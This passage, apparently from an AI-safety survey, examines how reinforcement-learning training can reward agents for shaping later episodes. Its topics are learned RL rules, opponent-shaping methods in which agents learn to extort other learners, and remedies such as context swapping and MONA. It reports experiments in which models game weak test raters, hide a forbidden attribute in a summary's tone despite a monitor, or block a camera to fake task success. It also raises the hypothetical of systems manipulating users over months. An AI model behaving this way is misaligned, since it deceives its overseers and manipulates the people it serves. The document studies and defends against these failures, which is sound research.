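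3. Each agent changes its weights to move its outputs towards the targets.
4. The outer loop estimates how well the updated agents perform and calculates a meta-gradient back through a sliding window of 20 updates.
5. It adjusts the rule network. When an agent's lifetime ends, a new agent with fresh weights replaces it.

The lifetimes lasted 20, 50, 100 or 200 million steps. Training on 57 Atari games produced the first rule, Disco57. Training for Disco103 added two more collections of games, ProcGen and DMLab-30. A summary of the article, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), gives Disco57's Atari score as 13.86, higher than that of any earlier hand-designed rule. The score is the average of the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1. Disco57 had trained on those games, but it also did well on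 ProcGen, which was not part of its training.

The rule developed predictions that identify important upcoming events, such as large rewards and changes in how randomly the agent will act. Like value estimates, these predictions can bring information about later rewards into an update based on a short stretch of experience.

As in RL², giving the network a termination flag as an input doesn't determine how credit is assigned across episodes. Without a built-in factor of 1 − f, the rule network has to learn how to use the flag. In games that restart, rewards in the next episode don't depend on actions in this one, so crediting these actions for those rewards only adds noise. Outer-loop training should therefore favor rules that don't do so.

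That reason comes from the games, though. If actions in one episode improved the next, and the outer loop's return included both episodes, the same procedure could train the rule to pass credit across the flag. A finished rule moved into such an environment would presumably keep treating flags the same way, because its weights no longer change, but further training there could change how it treats them.

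### Memory that lasts a whole lifetime

DiscoRL has a second way to carry information across episode boundaries. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, examined the published Disco103 rule, which contains two recurrent networks. One has 256 units and processes stretches of experience. The other has 128 units and keeps its state from one update to the next for as long as the agent trains. Even if a designer reset the first network at every termination flag, as in LPG, the second could carry information from one episode into updates made many episodes later.

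To find out what this lasting memory does, Luo erased it after every update while agents learned Catch, a game in which a paddle has to catch a falling ball. With ordinary rewards, agents scored 0.99 out of 1 with or without the memory. When Luo divided all rewards by 1,000, agents with the memory still scored 0.83, while agents without it scored 0.004.

Luo also started an agent with tiny rewards from the memory of an agent with huge rewards. The agent scored 0.53 when the memory could keep changing, but 0.02 when Luo restored the borrowed memory after every update. Across runs on a given game, differences in reward size accounted for at least 97% of the variation in the final memories. The memory therefore seems mainly to record how large the rewards are, so that the rule can adjust its updates to match.

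This information comes from earlier episodes, but the agent gets no reward for changing later ones. Catch also restarts after every ball, so an agent can make its next episode easier only by learning.

Another of Luo's experiments hid the termination flags but left the resets in place. In a small version of the game Breakout, this lowered the reward rate of Disco103's agents by 0.004 per step, from roughly 0.09. On Catch, the score of A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm, fell from 0.996 to 0.001 without the flags and returned to 0.992 with an artificial flag every 29 steps. Because the games differ, we can't compare the drops directly. A rule that works without flags might also still stop assigning credit across a flag when it receives one. Testing this would require keeping the flag and placing a reward after it that depends on actions taken before it.

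### Rules that know how much time is left

An agent trained by a learned rule should explore less as its lifetime runs out, just as an RL² agent should within a trial, so the rule may need the remaining lifetime as an input. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jackson, Lu and colleagues, 2024) added two inputs to LPG, the fraction of the lifetime that had passed and the logarithm of its total length.

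When trained with meta-gradients, the rule made almost no use of the second input. The size of its updates changed over training, but in much the same way for short and long lifetimes. Jackson and colleagues then trained the same rule with evolution strategies, which do not differentiate through the agent's updates. With the resulting rule, agents explored for longer when their lifetimes were longer, and returns were higher at every lifetime length tested.

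An evolution strategy improves a rule with parameters φ as follows:

1. Draw a list of random numbers ε, one for each parameter, and create two candidate rules, φ + σε and φ − σε, where σ sets the size of the change.
2. Train a new agent from scratch with each candidate, for a whole lifetime.
3. Score each candidate by its agent's final return, F.
4. Move φ towards the candidate whose agent did better.
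5. Repeat with many different ε and average the moves.

The average estimates the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\Big(F(\phi+\sigma\epsilon)-F(\phi-\sigma\epsilon)\Big)\right]$$

Jackson and colleagues tested both members of a pair on the same task and used only which one did better, so that tasks with large rewards wouldn't dominate. The memory this method needs doesn't grow with the number of updates.

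Like selection among whole learners, it also counts every effect on the final score, because it runs the whole process and compares the results. If a rule helped by making the agent explore or change its surroundings, the score includes that benefit even though no derivative captures it.

### What this does in the repeated-choice game

Nobody has reported running an evolution strategy on the repeated-choice game, but we can work out what to expect from the payoffs. If each move is a one-step episode followed by a termination flag, a learned rule with one parameter, w, could credit each move with its own reward plus w times the next reward, which comes after the flag. With w = 0, no credit crosses the episode boundary. Otherwise, w acts like a discount factor, with the same threshold of 1/2 for cooperation.

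Suppose w starts at 0 and the outer loop compares w = 0.1 with w = −0.1. Both agents start out cooperating half the time and make 20 average updates with a learning rate of 1. The agent with w = 0.1 then cooperates 16% of the time and the other 11%, because a higher w slows the drift towards defection. If they keep those policies, their average rewards per move are −0.42 and −0.45 respectively. The outer loop therefore raises w, and further rounds can take it past 1/2. A meta-gradient that counted only the reward before the flag would lower w instead, just as a reference discount of 0 lowers a tuned discount.

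A longer lifetime can make this incentive harder to find. After 2,000 updates, both agents defect more than 99.8% of the time, and their scores differ by only about 0.0002, so random variation would easily hide the difference. The outer loop would then need larger random changes to find it. With σ = 0.5, about one candidate in six has a w above 1/2, and agents trained with those candidates learn to cooperate and score close to 0.

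A rule with access to the time remaining could do even better by having the agent cooperate until the last move and then defect. If the score is only the reward for the last move, this earns 1/2 instead of 0.

Credit for an agent's actions still ends with its lifetime. Suppose each new agent inherits a world from an earlier one, and the outer loop assigns these worlds at random. An agent that leaves its world in good condition then helps whichever candidate inherits it, and that candidate has a newly sampled perturbation ε. This help only adds noise to the comparison between candidates, so the outer loop doesn't favour rules that provide it. Evolution strategies also don't copy agents, so the rule has to produce the behaviour anew in every lifetime, as with hand tuning.

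### Evidence that learned rules trade early reward for late reward

Jackson and colleagues found that, partway through training, agents on a long schedule usually did worse than agents on a short schedule had done after the same number of steps. The long-schedule agents later surpassed the short-schedule agents' final scores. The researchers describe this as sacrificing performance during training for a better result at the end.

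A related rule, trained only on a small version of Space Invaders, showed how such a schedule can work. Early in an agent's lifetime, it encouraged varied actions and responded strongly to good results. Towards the end, it reversed both tendencies. Agents trained with it often overtook those trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, only late in training.

Learned rules can accept lower reward in early episodes to get higher reward in late ones, so they don't necessarily maximise each episode's reward separately over an agent's lifetime. Because the training games restart between episodes, the agents could gain from this trade only by learning more in the early episodes.

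Jackson and colleagues attribute the failure of meta-gradients to the short window, and suggest that truncated training may be unable to discover rules whose benefits appear only after many updates. That is plausible, since exploration may take thousands of updates to improve an agent's returns and the window covered only a few. However, evolution strategies differ from LPG's meta-gradient in other ways too. They account for how a rule changes the data an agent collects, and they avoid the unstable derivatives that long chains of updates produce. A meta-gradient with a longer window might therefore still fail to capture the benefit of exploring.

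Goldie and colleagues compared further ways of finding rules, including having a language model write them as code. Given a good hand-written algorithm and the results of earlier proposals, the model proposes the next one. Such a search typically tests tens of candidates, while an earlier search that mutated programs at random tested 30,000. Language models found effective algorithms with little experience as long as the starting algorithm was good. Because the search selects the program whose agents end with the highest return, every effect on that return again counts towards selection. But a person can read the resulting code and check what it does with a termination flag, which is much harder with DiscoRL's network.

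### Discovery on a small budget

DiscoRL needed far more computing power than most researchers have. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, tried DiscoRL's procedure on a much smaller scale, replacing the human-designed games with 16 games generated by random neural networks. Every episode lasted exactly 128 steps. Agent lifetimes ranged from 100,000 to 1 million steps and averaged about 250,000.

| Rule | One agent's lifetime, in steps | Experience used to discover the rule | Hardware |
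|---|---|---|---|
| LPG | 1 to 30 million | about 10 billion steps | 16 TPU cores for about 24 hours |
| DiscoRL | 20 to 200 million | about 34 billion steps (Disco57) | 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours (Disco103) |
| GREMLIN | 100,000 to 1 million | 225 million steps | 616 GPU-hours on eight graphics cards |

The steps aren't equivalent, because DiscoRL's agents learned from images and GREMLIN's learned from short lists of numbers. GREMLIN's rule trained better agents than its random starting version on all 26 games that Gaspard tested, including six designed by people, but DQN, a standard algorithm from the 2010s, beat GREMLIN's rule on 25 of them. Gaspard ran the discovery process only once, so we don't know how reliably it works.

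The result matters here mostly because the cost is low enough for one independent researcher to train a learned rule, though not yet a competitive one, and to choose the environments. GREMLIN's games restart after 128 steps, but the same procedure would run on games that don't.

### Has anyone tested a learned rule for input-shaping?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a learned reinforcement-learning rule trains agents to give up reward in one episode to make a later episode's inputs easier. LPG, DiscoRL and GREMLIN all learned from games that restart, and their developers measured how well agents performed.

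A first test would need few resources because DeepMind has released Disco103's weights. A researcher could use the rule to train agents in the repeated-choice game, with a termination flag after every move. If the agents defected, that would mean the rule treats the flags as boundaries, at least in this game. If they cooperated, the researcher could erase the lifetime memory and see whether they then defected. Training new rules in the same game, some with meta-gradients and some with evolution strategies, would show whether the outer loop itself trains a rule to optimize across the flags.

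The closest existing work, Luo and Li's *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), used Disco103 to train agents alongside partners that were also learning. A partner that learns from shared experience is a form of carry-over, since the agent's behaviour affects how the partner acts later. In one task, two simulated robots fly in formation and can shelter each other from the wind. Agents trained with Disco103 learned much better when the partner learned from their shared flights than when it learned in a separate copy of the world.

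That doesn't show that the agents steered their partners. A partner that practises with an agent will adapt to it even if the agent does nothing to encourage this. In a navigation task, the pair's return rose by 1.07 over a short training run. But when Luo and Li paired the trained agent with the untrained version of its partner, the return was 0.12 lower than at the start. The partner's adaptation had hidden the agent's lack of progress. An outer loop that scored rules by the pair's return would have rewarded the agent's rule for the improvement.

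Luo and Li also continued to train the rule with a learning partner present, which comes nearer to the test we'd want. Some rules trained with a partner that learned from the shared experience, and others with a partner that learned elsewhere. Luo and Li then used each rule with new agents under both conditions. On average, rules did not do detectably better under the condition they had trained in. However, the meta-gradient covered only four updates and each training lifetime only 128 steps, so an agent that gave up reward to influence its partner had little time to benefit. Luo and Li also measured how well the agents coordinated, and didn't check whether any agent had accepted a lower reward to change what its partner learned.

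## Agents trained to influence how other agents learn

When two agents train together, the game may restart after every episode, but what each agent has learned from the other carries over. Luo and Li point out that rules like Disco103 don't account for this effect, because they never calculate how a change in the agent would alter its partner's next update. Opponent-shaping methods deliberately include the effect in the training objective. An "opponent" here is any other learner, even one whose interests partly match the agent's own.

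### The prisoner's dilemma against a learner

Most of this work uses the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents repeatedly choose, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets −3 and the defector gets 0. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. The agents update their policies only between episodes.

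A naive learner raises its own return per episode and treats the other player as fixed. To see how another agent could exploit this, suppose the naive learner has only one number to learn, its probability p of cooperating. The other agent, the shaper, cooperates with probability x if the learner cooperated in the last round and y if it defected. In a long episode, their average rewards per round are

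$$\text{learner: } -2+2y+p\,\big(2(x-y)-1\big)\qquad \text{shaper: } -2-y+p\,\big(2-(x-y)\big)$$

The learner gains by cooperating more whenever x − y is above 1/2. This is the same threshold as in the repeated-choice game, with x − y in place of the discount, because cooperation again costs half of what it can bring back. Once the learner has finished adapting, the results are:

| Shaper's policy | What the learner learns | Shaper's reward | Learner's reward |
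|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | to defect | −2 | −2 |
| Copy the learner's last move (tit-for-tat) | to cooperate | −1 | −1 |
| Return 60% of the learner's cooperation, never cooperate otherwise | to cooperate | −0.6 | −1.8 |

Researchers call the last policy extortion. The learner does slightly better by cooperating than by defecting, but most of the gain goes to the shaper.

An agent rewarded per episode wouldn't learn this policy against such a learner. For a fixed p, raising x lowers the agent's reward by p per unit, so training pushes x down to 0. The learner then learns to defect, and both get −2. Training favors extortion only if it credits the agent for what the learner does after updating.

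### LOLA

Foerster and colleagues' method, LOLA, gives the agent credit for the learner's next update. The agent doesn't maximise its return V₁ against the opponent's present weights θ₂. It maximises its return against the weights the opponent will have after one naive update with learning rate η:

$$V_1\big(\theta_1,\;\theta_2+\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2\big)$$

Differentiating this adds a term to the ordinary policy gradient, which multiplies how much the agent gains from a change in the opponent by how much the agent's own weights affect that change:

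$$\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$$

In the simplified game, suppose the shaper always defects, the learner cooperates 10% of the time, and η is 0.1. Each unit increase in x lowers the shaper's current payoff by 0.1. It also adds 0.2 to the learner's next change in p, and each unit of p adds 2 to a defector's payoff, so the later gain is 0.4. LOLA therefore raises x, while an ordinary policy gradient would lower it.

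But LOLA includes the benefit of only one update. As the learner cooperates more often, the shaper has to cooperate more in return, and the reward it gives up by doing so soon equals the benefit. With these numbers, the pair would settle where the learner cooperates only 30% of the time.

In the full game, where both agents can react to the last round, a LOLA agent playing a naive learner averaged −1.28, while the naive learner averaged −1.54. Two naive learners averaged about −1.98 each. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and learned tit-for-tat in 81% of runs, compared with 21% for naive pairs.

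These LOLA agents had direct access to their opponent's weights. Foerster and colleagues also tested agents that had to estimate the opponent's policy from its behaviour. They used a game in which two players collect coins, and each loses points when the other takes a coin of their colour. About 60% of the coins picked up by the agents that estimated the policy were their own colour, compared with about 80% for agents with access to the weights.

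### Credit for the opponent's whole training

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, extended the credit over many updates. Their method, M-FOS, treats an entire episode as a single step of a larger game:

1. A meta-agent observes the policies that both players used in the last episode.
2. It outputs the policy that its own player will use in the next one.
3. The players play the episode, and the meta-agent receives its player's return as the reward for that step.
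4. The opponent updates its weights as usual.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the meta-agent plays through 100 opponent updates, and training maximises its total reward across them. It then faces a new opponent with random weights. The method doesn't need derivatives of the opponent's learning rule, because it only compares the total rewards that different choices produce.

Suppose the learner in the simplified game starts at p = 0.1 and a trial has ten episodes. With η = 0.1, tit-for-tat raises p by 0.1 per episode and constant defection lowers it by 0.1.

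| Shaper's plan | Shaper's average reward | Learner's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Defect throughout | −1.98 | −2.01 |
| Tit-for-tat throughout | −1.45 | −1.45 |
| Tit-for-tat for seven episodes, then defect | −1.30 | −1.93 |

Playing tit-for-tat instead of defecting lowers the shaper's reward by 0.1 in the first episode and 0.7 in the seventh, so an agent rewarded per episode would defect in both. In a longer trial, the shaper could bring the learner to full cooperation and then alternate between defection and tit-for-tat. The shaper's reward would then average −0.55 and the learner's −2.05, which is less than the learner would get by always defecting. The learner keeps returning to cooperation because each of its updates is based on the episode that has just ended.

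The trained agents did much the same. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the naive learner was cooperative enough, then alternated between a defecting policy and one close to extortion. M-FOS averaged −0.51 and the learner averaged −2.14. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two optimisers and reported the better result; the other optimiser gave M-FOS an average of −0.745.

### Is it the credit or the memory?

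M-FOS has both a long credit window and information about earlier episodes, so we can't tell from its success which one matters. Later experiments partly separate their effects.

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) simplifies M-FOS to a single recurrent network, Shaper, which keeps its hidden state between episodes as RL² does. The paper compares Shaper with an earlier method, Good Shepherd, whose return also covers the whole trial but whose network sees only the last round. Against naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma, Shaper averaged −0.1 and its opponents −2.8, while Good Shepherd averaged −1.0 and its opponents −1.3. Two naive learners playing each other got −2.0 each, so a return over the whole trial seems to help a good deal even without memory. The comparison isn't clean, though, because Good Shepherd and the naive learners also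 used different training algorithms.

Better evidence comes from Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. They gave a shaper and a naive learner the same kind of policy, made up of five numbers that set the probability of cooperating in the opening round and after each of the four possible outcomes. Such a policy can't store anything about earlier episodes. The shaper still learned extortion, even when it started by always defecting, because its gradient included the effect of its moves on the learner's later updates. The training algorithm accounted for how the opponent learns, so the agent didn't have to remember it.

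They also ran nearly the opposite test, with recurrent networks that remembered all twenty episodes of a trial. The naive learner played 16 games in parallel and updated on their average. Suppose a generous move reduces the shaper's reward by 1 but would add 3 later if the learner trained on that game alone. Because the learner averages over the games, the move adds only 3/16 in each one, but the total gain across all 16 is still 3. Meulemans and colleagues' method, COALA-PG, compares the loss of 1 with that total. The policy gradient that Lu and colleagues used for larger games compares it with the average of 3/16, as if later episodes counted one-sixteenth as much.

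COALA-PG produced agents that extorted naive learners, while agents trained with the other weighting, using the same network and memory, defected from the beginning. All of these methods ignore the termination signals between episodes, so they nominally have the same credit window, but whether the agents learned to shape other agents' learning depended on how much credit crossed episode boundaries.

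Memory matters more for detecting when to exploit an opponent. When Khan and colleagues stopped the opponent from learning after two episodes, Shaper changed its play in response and averaged −0.8, while a version without memory across episodes averaged −1.25. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, wiping Shaper's memory between two-round episodes lowered its score from 0.5 to 0. With 100-round episodes, it scored 0.5 either way because it could infer the opponent's current policy within the episode.

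A fully clean test would let the agent keep its memory across episodes but count only rewards from the current episode in the return. We expect such an agent would use its memory to predict and exploit the opponent, but would not give up reward to change the opponent.

### When shaping leads to cooperation

Two shapers often treat each other better than they treat a naive learner. Against a policy that reciprocates 60% of cooperative moves, each cooperative move lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and brings back 1.2 on average, so the agent gains by cooperating more. If both agents start with such policies, training pushes each of them to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues saw this when agents that had learned to extort naive learners then trained against each other.

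Their shapers learned to cooperate only when the training population included naive learners. Groups of only shapers got stuck in mutual defection because none of them updated during a trial, so none could observe how its behaviour affected another's learning. In mixed groups, interacting with naive learners rewarded shapers for abandoning defection, and interacting with other shapers rewarded them for switching from extortion to cooperation.

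Looking further ahead doesn't always help. In the same paper, pairs of LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few updates ahead, but with 20 updates they tried to extort each other and both did worse. LOLA assumes its opponent is a naive learner, which is wrong when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without adapting itself. The choice of optimiser can also matter. When Lu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to train M-FOS against LOLA, M-FOS averaged −0.73 and LOLA −2.09, but with a policy gradient method both got about −1.

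Shaping can also help a naive learner. In one of Khan and colleagues' grid worlds, players collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins, which determine how they play when they meet. Two naive learners each earned 5.56 per episode, while Shaper earned 22.44 and its naive opponent earned 21.49. Shaper took almost all the coins early in the trial, especially the defect coins, so its opponent mostly practised cooperating. In another game, agents scored well by grabbing every coin before a novice could reach it, which prevented the novice from learning. An agent can therefore earn a high return either by teaching its opponent or by keeping it incompetent.

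### Language models as shapers

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of small language models, both Gemma-2-2b, to play simple games by outputting one token per move. Each trial had five episodes of 20 rounds. One model, the naive learner, updated after every episode on that episode's return. The other, the shaper, updated only after the trial, on the total return, and its prompt included a running count of how often each outcome had occurred.

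In one prisoner's dilemma experiment, where mutual defection gives each player 1 point, two naive models scored 1.00 each. When a shaper played instead of one of them, it scored 3.96 and its opponent scored 0.10. The opponent could have scored at least 1 by always defecting, so this result depends on an opponent that has learned a bad response and not yet corrected it. The scores also come from games played after training, so they leave out any points the shaper gave up during training. In the stag hunt, a game where both players do best if they coordinate, a shaper raised both players' scores from 1.30 to 3.96.

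Giving one naive model a summary of the current episode, without extending its return, wasn't enough to produce shaping. A richer prompt alone therefore doesn't explain the result. But the summary didn't cover earlier episodes, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the credit window from that of long-term memory. The experiments used one small model and fixed moves, and the models couldn't communicate with each other.

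In all of these experiments, the opponent learns between episodes. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studies opponents that learn within an episode. The researchers trained a sequence model against many random fixed strategies, without telling it which one it was facing. The model learned to identify its opponent during a 100-round episode and switch to the best response. The researchers then froze the model's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the model by exploiting the way it adapted from round to round.

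The new agent was trained with per-episode myopia, meaning its return ended with the episode, yet it learned to shape another learner. Limiting credit to one episode blocks only shaping that pays off in a later episode. When two of these extorting agents trained against each other, they too moved towards cooperation. Agents trained on a mixture of fixed strategies and other learners also cooperated. Agents that trained without the fixed strategies, or that were told whom they were facing, defected, presumably because they no longer needed to learn about their opponent during play.

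### From simulated opponents to people

Users also keep learning between episodes, so a system whose return covers months of use can get credit for changing what they ask for or accept. Deleting its record of past conversations wouldn't remove that credit. Similarly, Meulemans and colleagues' policies, each defined by five numbers, learned extortion even though they had no memory between episodes.

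The amount of practice is harder to reproduce with real users. Meulemans and colleagues' settings imply 128 simulated opponents per update and 3,000 updates, or about 384,000 opponent lifetimes of 20 episodes each. Real people can't be reset to their initial state for another attempt. A large service has enough users to supply many lifetimes in parallel, but if each one lasts months, the system gets very few updates. Training on simulated users would be much faster, but what the system learned would transfer only to the extent that real people learn in the way the simulation assumes.

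People also don't learn like naive gradient learners. They can recognise an unfair partner, warn others and leave. Lu and colleagues note that an agent could in principle overcome extortion by understanding that its opponent can change too, and punishing that opponent. A user who cancels a subscription in protest is doing roughly the same thing. The extreme scores in these games are therefore weak evidence of how far a system could push its users. Gentler influence, which leaves users satisfied, might meet less resistance.

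A person may be easier to influence than the simulated learners in one respect, because people learn mostly from their own experience, while averaging over 16 games dilutes the effect of any single move on a simulated learner. Machine learners are still more like the learners in the experiments, and Lu and colleagues suggest that their method could shape trading models, recommenders and other systems trained on real-world data. For example, a seller's bot might click on articles or products in patterns chosen to change what a recommender learns.

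People learn within a single conversation too. Suppose a tutoring system is rewarded based on a student's ratings over a two-hour session. It could lower the student's expectations early on and get better ratings for the rest of the session. Ending the credit window with the session would leave that incentive in place.

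## Ways to keep credit inside the episode, and their cost

A designer can stop training from rewarding an agent for shaping its later inputs by removing the carry-over between episodes, shortening the credit window, or limiting the outer loop's ways of restoring the credit. All of these remedies have drawbacks, and many of them also stop training from rewarding exploration.

### Resets and recorded data

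Suppose the designer of the repeated-choice game draws the previous move at random before every step. An agent that always cooperates then averages −1/2, and one that always defects averages 0. Population-based training would favour the defector, because no learner can inherit a better state than another.

A reset works only if it covers everything the agent can change. Restoring a code base after each job isn't enough if the agent can leave notes on another server. The starting state must also be one the agent hasn't influenced. If a news site builds simulated readers from last month's clicks, each reset returns the recommender to an audience it has already changed.

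Training on recorded data also removes the carry-over, because the learner's actions can't change the records. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* describes this as a common but potentially brittle way to hide an incentive. The protection weakens once the trained model produces the next batch of records. If the site retrains every month and keeps the version that was most accurate during its month, it is comparing versions on audiences those versions have shaped.

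The length of the return matters even when an agent trains on fixed records. A log covering a year of each reader's activity contains evidence of which articles made readers easier to predict later. An agent trained on year-long returns could learn from the log to recommend those articles, without influencing any reader during training.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy for environments that can't reset, which they call context swapping:

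1. Make N copies of the environment and put one learner in each.
2. Let every learner observe, act and receive its reward.
3. Move every learner to the next copy in a fixed rotation, leaving the environments as they are.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and let the outer loop compare the learners after every T steps, where T is smaller than N.

Because N is larger than T, no learner returns to a copy before the outer loop acts. With three learners and an interval of two steps, the rotation looks like this:

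| Step | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learner 3 |
| 2 | Learner 3 | Learner 1 | Learner 2 |
| 3 | Learner 2 | Learner 3 | Learner 1 |

If learner 1 cooperates at step 1, it loses 1/2, and learner 3 receives the extra 1 at step 2. Population-based training ranks the learners against each other, so learner 1 has lowered its own reward to raise a rival's. Swapping also breaks the correlation that let cooperators win when the interval was one step, because a learner's reward now depends on another learner's previous move.

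In the repeated-choice game and the guessing task, context swapping reduced far-sighted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. It also worked when a second REINFORCE loop replaced population-based training. With context swapping, Q-learners never settled on cooperating most of the time.

Small populations with short intervals were the exception. With ten learners and an interval of one step, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Krueger and colleagues don't explain this, but it may be due to chance. The outer loop replaces two of the ten learners after every move, based on a single noisy reward per learner, so all ten could soon descend from one that happened to start out cooperative with a low learning rate. Once the learners are nearly alike, replacing one with another changes little, and only the slow inner loop moves them back towards defecting.

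Context swapping failed on the simulated news site. With population-based training, it made no significant difference to how fast or how far the users changed. Without population-based training, it mainly made learning harder. In the appendix, Krueger and colleagues consider the method unsuitable there because the copies of the site diverge, so the best recommendations for one audience may be wrong for the next. A swapped learner leaves behind its changes to the world but keeps what it has learned, and that knowledge is useful only if the next copy resembles the last.

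*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) adds that each learner eventually returns to the same copy, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it. In the repeated-choice game, a move affects only the next reward, so a learner's earlier moves no longer matter when it returns, but changes to readers can last much longer.

Suppose a recommender gives up 1 point to make an audience worth 0.2 points more on each of the next 200 steps. If it stays with that audience, it gains 40 points. If 20 learners take turns with the audience, it is present for only 10 of those steps and gains 2 points. That is still more than it gave up, so an outer loop that rewards each learner's own total would favour giving up the point. An outer loop that only ranks the learners against each other would not, because each of the 19 rivals also gains 2 points and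 gives up nothing.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also ran the simulation themselves, with 100 random seeds. Swapping slowed learning at first, so users' interests drifted less. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and users' interests ended up drifting more. Simulated users always become more interested in what they see, so even random recommendations shift their interests somewhat. No remedy that acts only on incentives can prevent that part of the drift.

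### Closing the credit window

If carry-over is unavoidable, the designer can limit which later rewards count by ending the return at the termination signal and excluding any value estimate from the next episode. If the agent has lasting memory, the designer must also block the gradient that flows back through that memory. A low discount factor is less reliable than a cut-off, because a large enough later gain can outweigh the discounting.

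The outer loop must not be able to undo these choices, so the designer has to keep the discount fixed, or at least evaluate it with a measure that also stops at the episode boundary.

The outer loop's test also needs a starting state that the learner didn't choose. The learner can keep training in a persistent environment, as long as its score comes from a fresh one. In the repeated-choice game, a one-move test from a random state favours defecting, but three moves are enough to favour cooperating, so the designer has to reset the environment before every episode of the test, not only the first.

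For a recommender, this would mean testing every version on a new sample of readers who had never used it. A version that had driven away its erratic readers would not benefit from their absence, though it could still benefit from having collected more informative training data.

### Limiting what the outer loop can change

Another remedy is to let the outer loop tune only a few settings and to start every new learner with fresh weights, so that the outer loop can't copy learned behavior from one learner to the next.

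This helps only if the settings don't determine how later rewards count, which rules out tuning the discount. Even tuning the learning rate can cause problems. A new agent in the repeated-choice game cooperates about half the time and averages −0.25 per move, while an agent that has learned to defect averages −0.5. An outer loop that compared agents by reward would select a learning rate near 0, and the agent would never learn to defect.

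Giving up weight copying also means giving up much of what makes population-based training useful in reinforcement learning.

### MONA

An agent that ignores later rewards can't learn to prepare for them, even where its designers want it to. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, supply the missing foresight through an overseer. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each action on its immediate reward plus an approval score:

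$$r_{\text{MONA}}=r^{I}+r^{A}$$

Here $r^I$ is the ordinary reward for the step and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training treats each step as a separate episode. In the repeated-choice game, an overseer who expects cooperating to raise the next reward by 1 adds 1 to the score for that move. Cooperating then scores 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 more than defecting, so the agent learns to cooperate even with a discount of 0. If the overseer sees no benefit in cooperating, the agent learns to defect.

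MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward in an unwanted way through several steps that work only in combination. The researchers formalise this with a causal diagram, in which arrows connect each action to the states and rewards it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path leads from its action through that thing to a reward that counts in training. Such paths run through all later states under ordinary training, but under MONA they end with the current step's reward and the overseer's approval. The agent may still gain by misleading the overseer about that step.

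Researchers at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automatic rater scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests that its code could easily pass. It earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code. Both received the same step-by-step rewards, so the difference came from whether the reward for the code counted towards writing the tests.

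In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its accuracy fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality, and the swap made no difference.

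A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the penalty doesn't explain why the model hid this information. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality, and it still hid it. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

The third setting was a grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in. In data released with the paper, ordinary training produced this trick in 91.5% of cases and MONA never did. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed this. The MONA agent completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

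### What the overseer may look at

MONA's protection depends on approval coming from a prediction. In the loan setting, the researchers also scored each summary by giving it to a frozen copy of the model and checking the resulting decision. The hidden signals came back, because the frozen copy responded to the summary's tone. The training algorithm still optimised one step at a time, but the approval now depended on the later result.

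The agent has the least room for such tricks when the overseer asks whether an action would help with the overseer's own plan. Asking how useful the action seems, given that the agent will keep acting, allows more strategies. Consulting a prediction market is riskier, because traders might notice the hidden nationality and forecast a high reward without saying why. An overseer who waits for the real outcome and assigns credit based on it is using ordinary reinforcement learning.

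Human judgement is expensive, so a trained model would probably supply much of the approval. Heath tried this in the grid world, using one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict the camera trick. Approval was the difference between the two predictions. The best run showed no cheating, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that has barely learned the task may not have learned to exploit the classifiers' mistakes either, so the result is little evidence that learned approval is safe.

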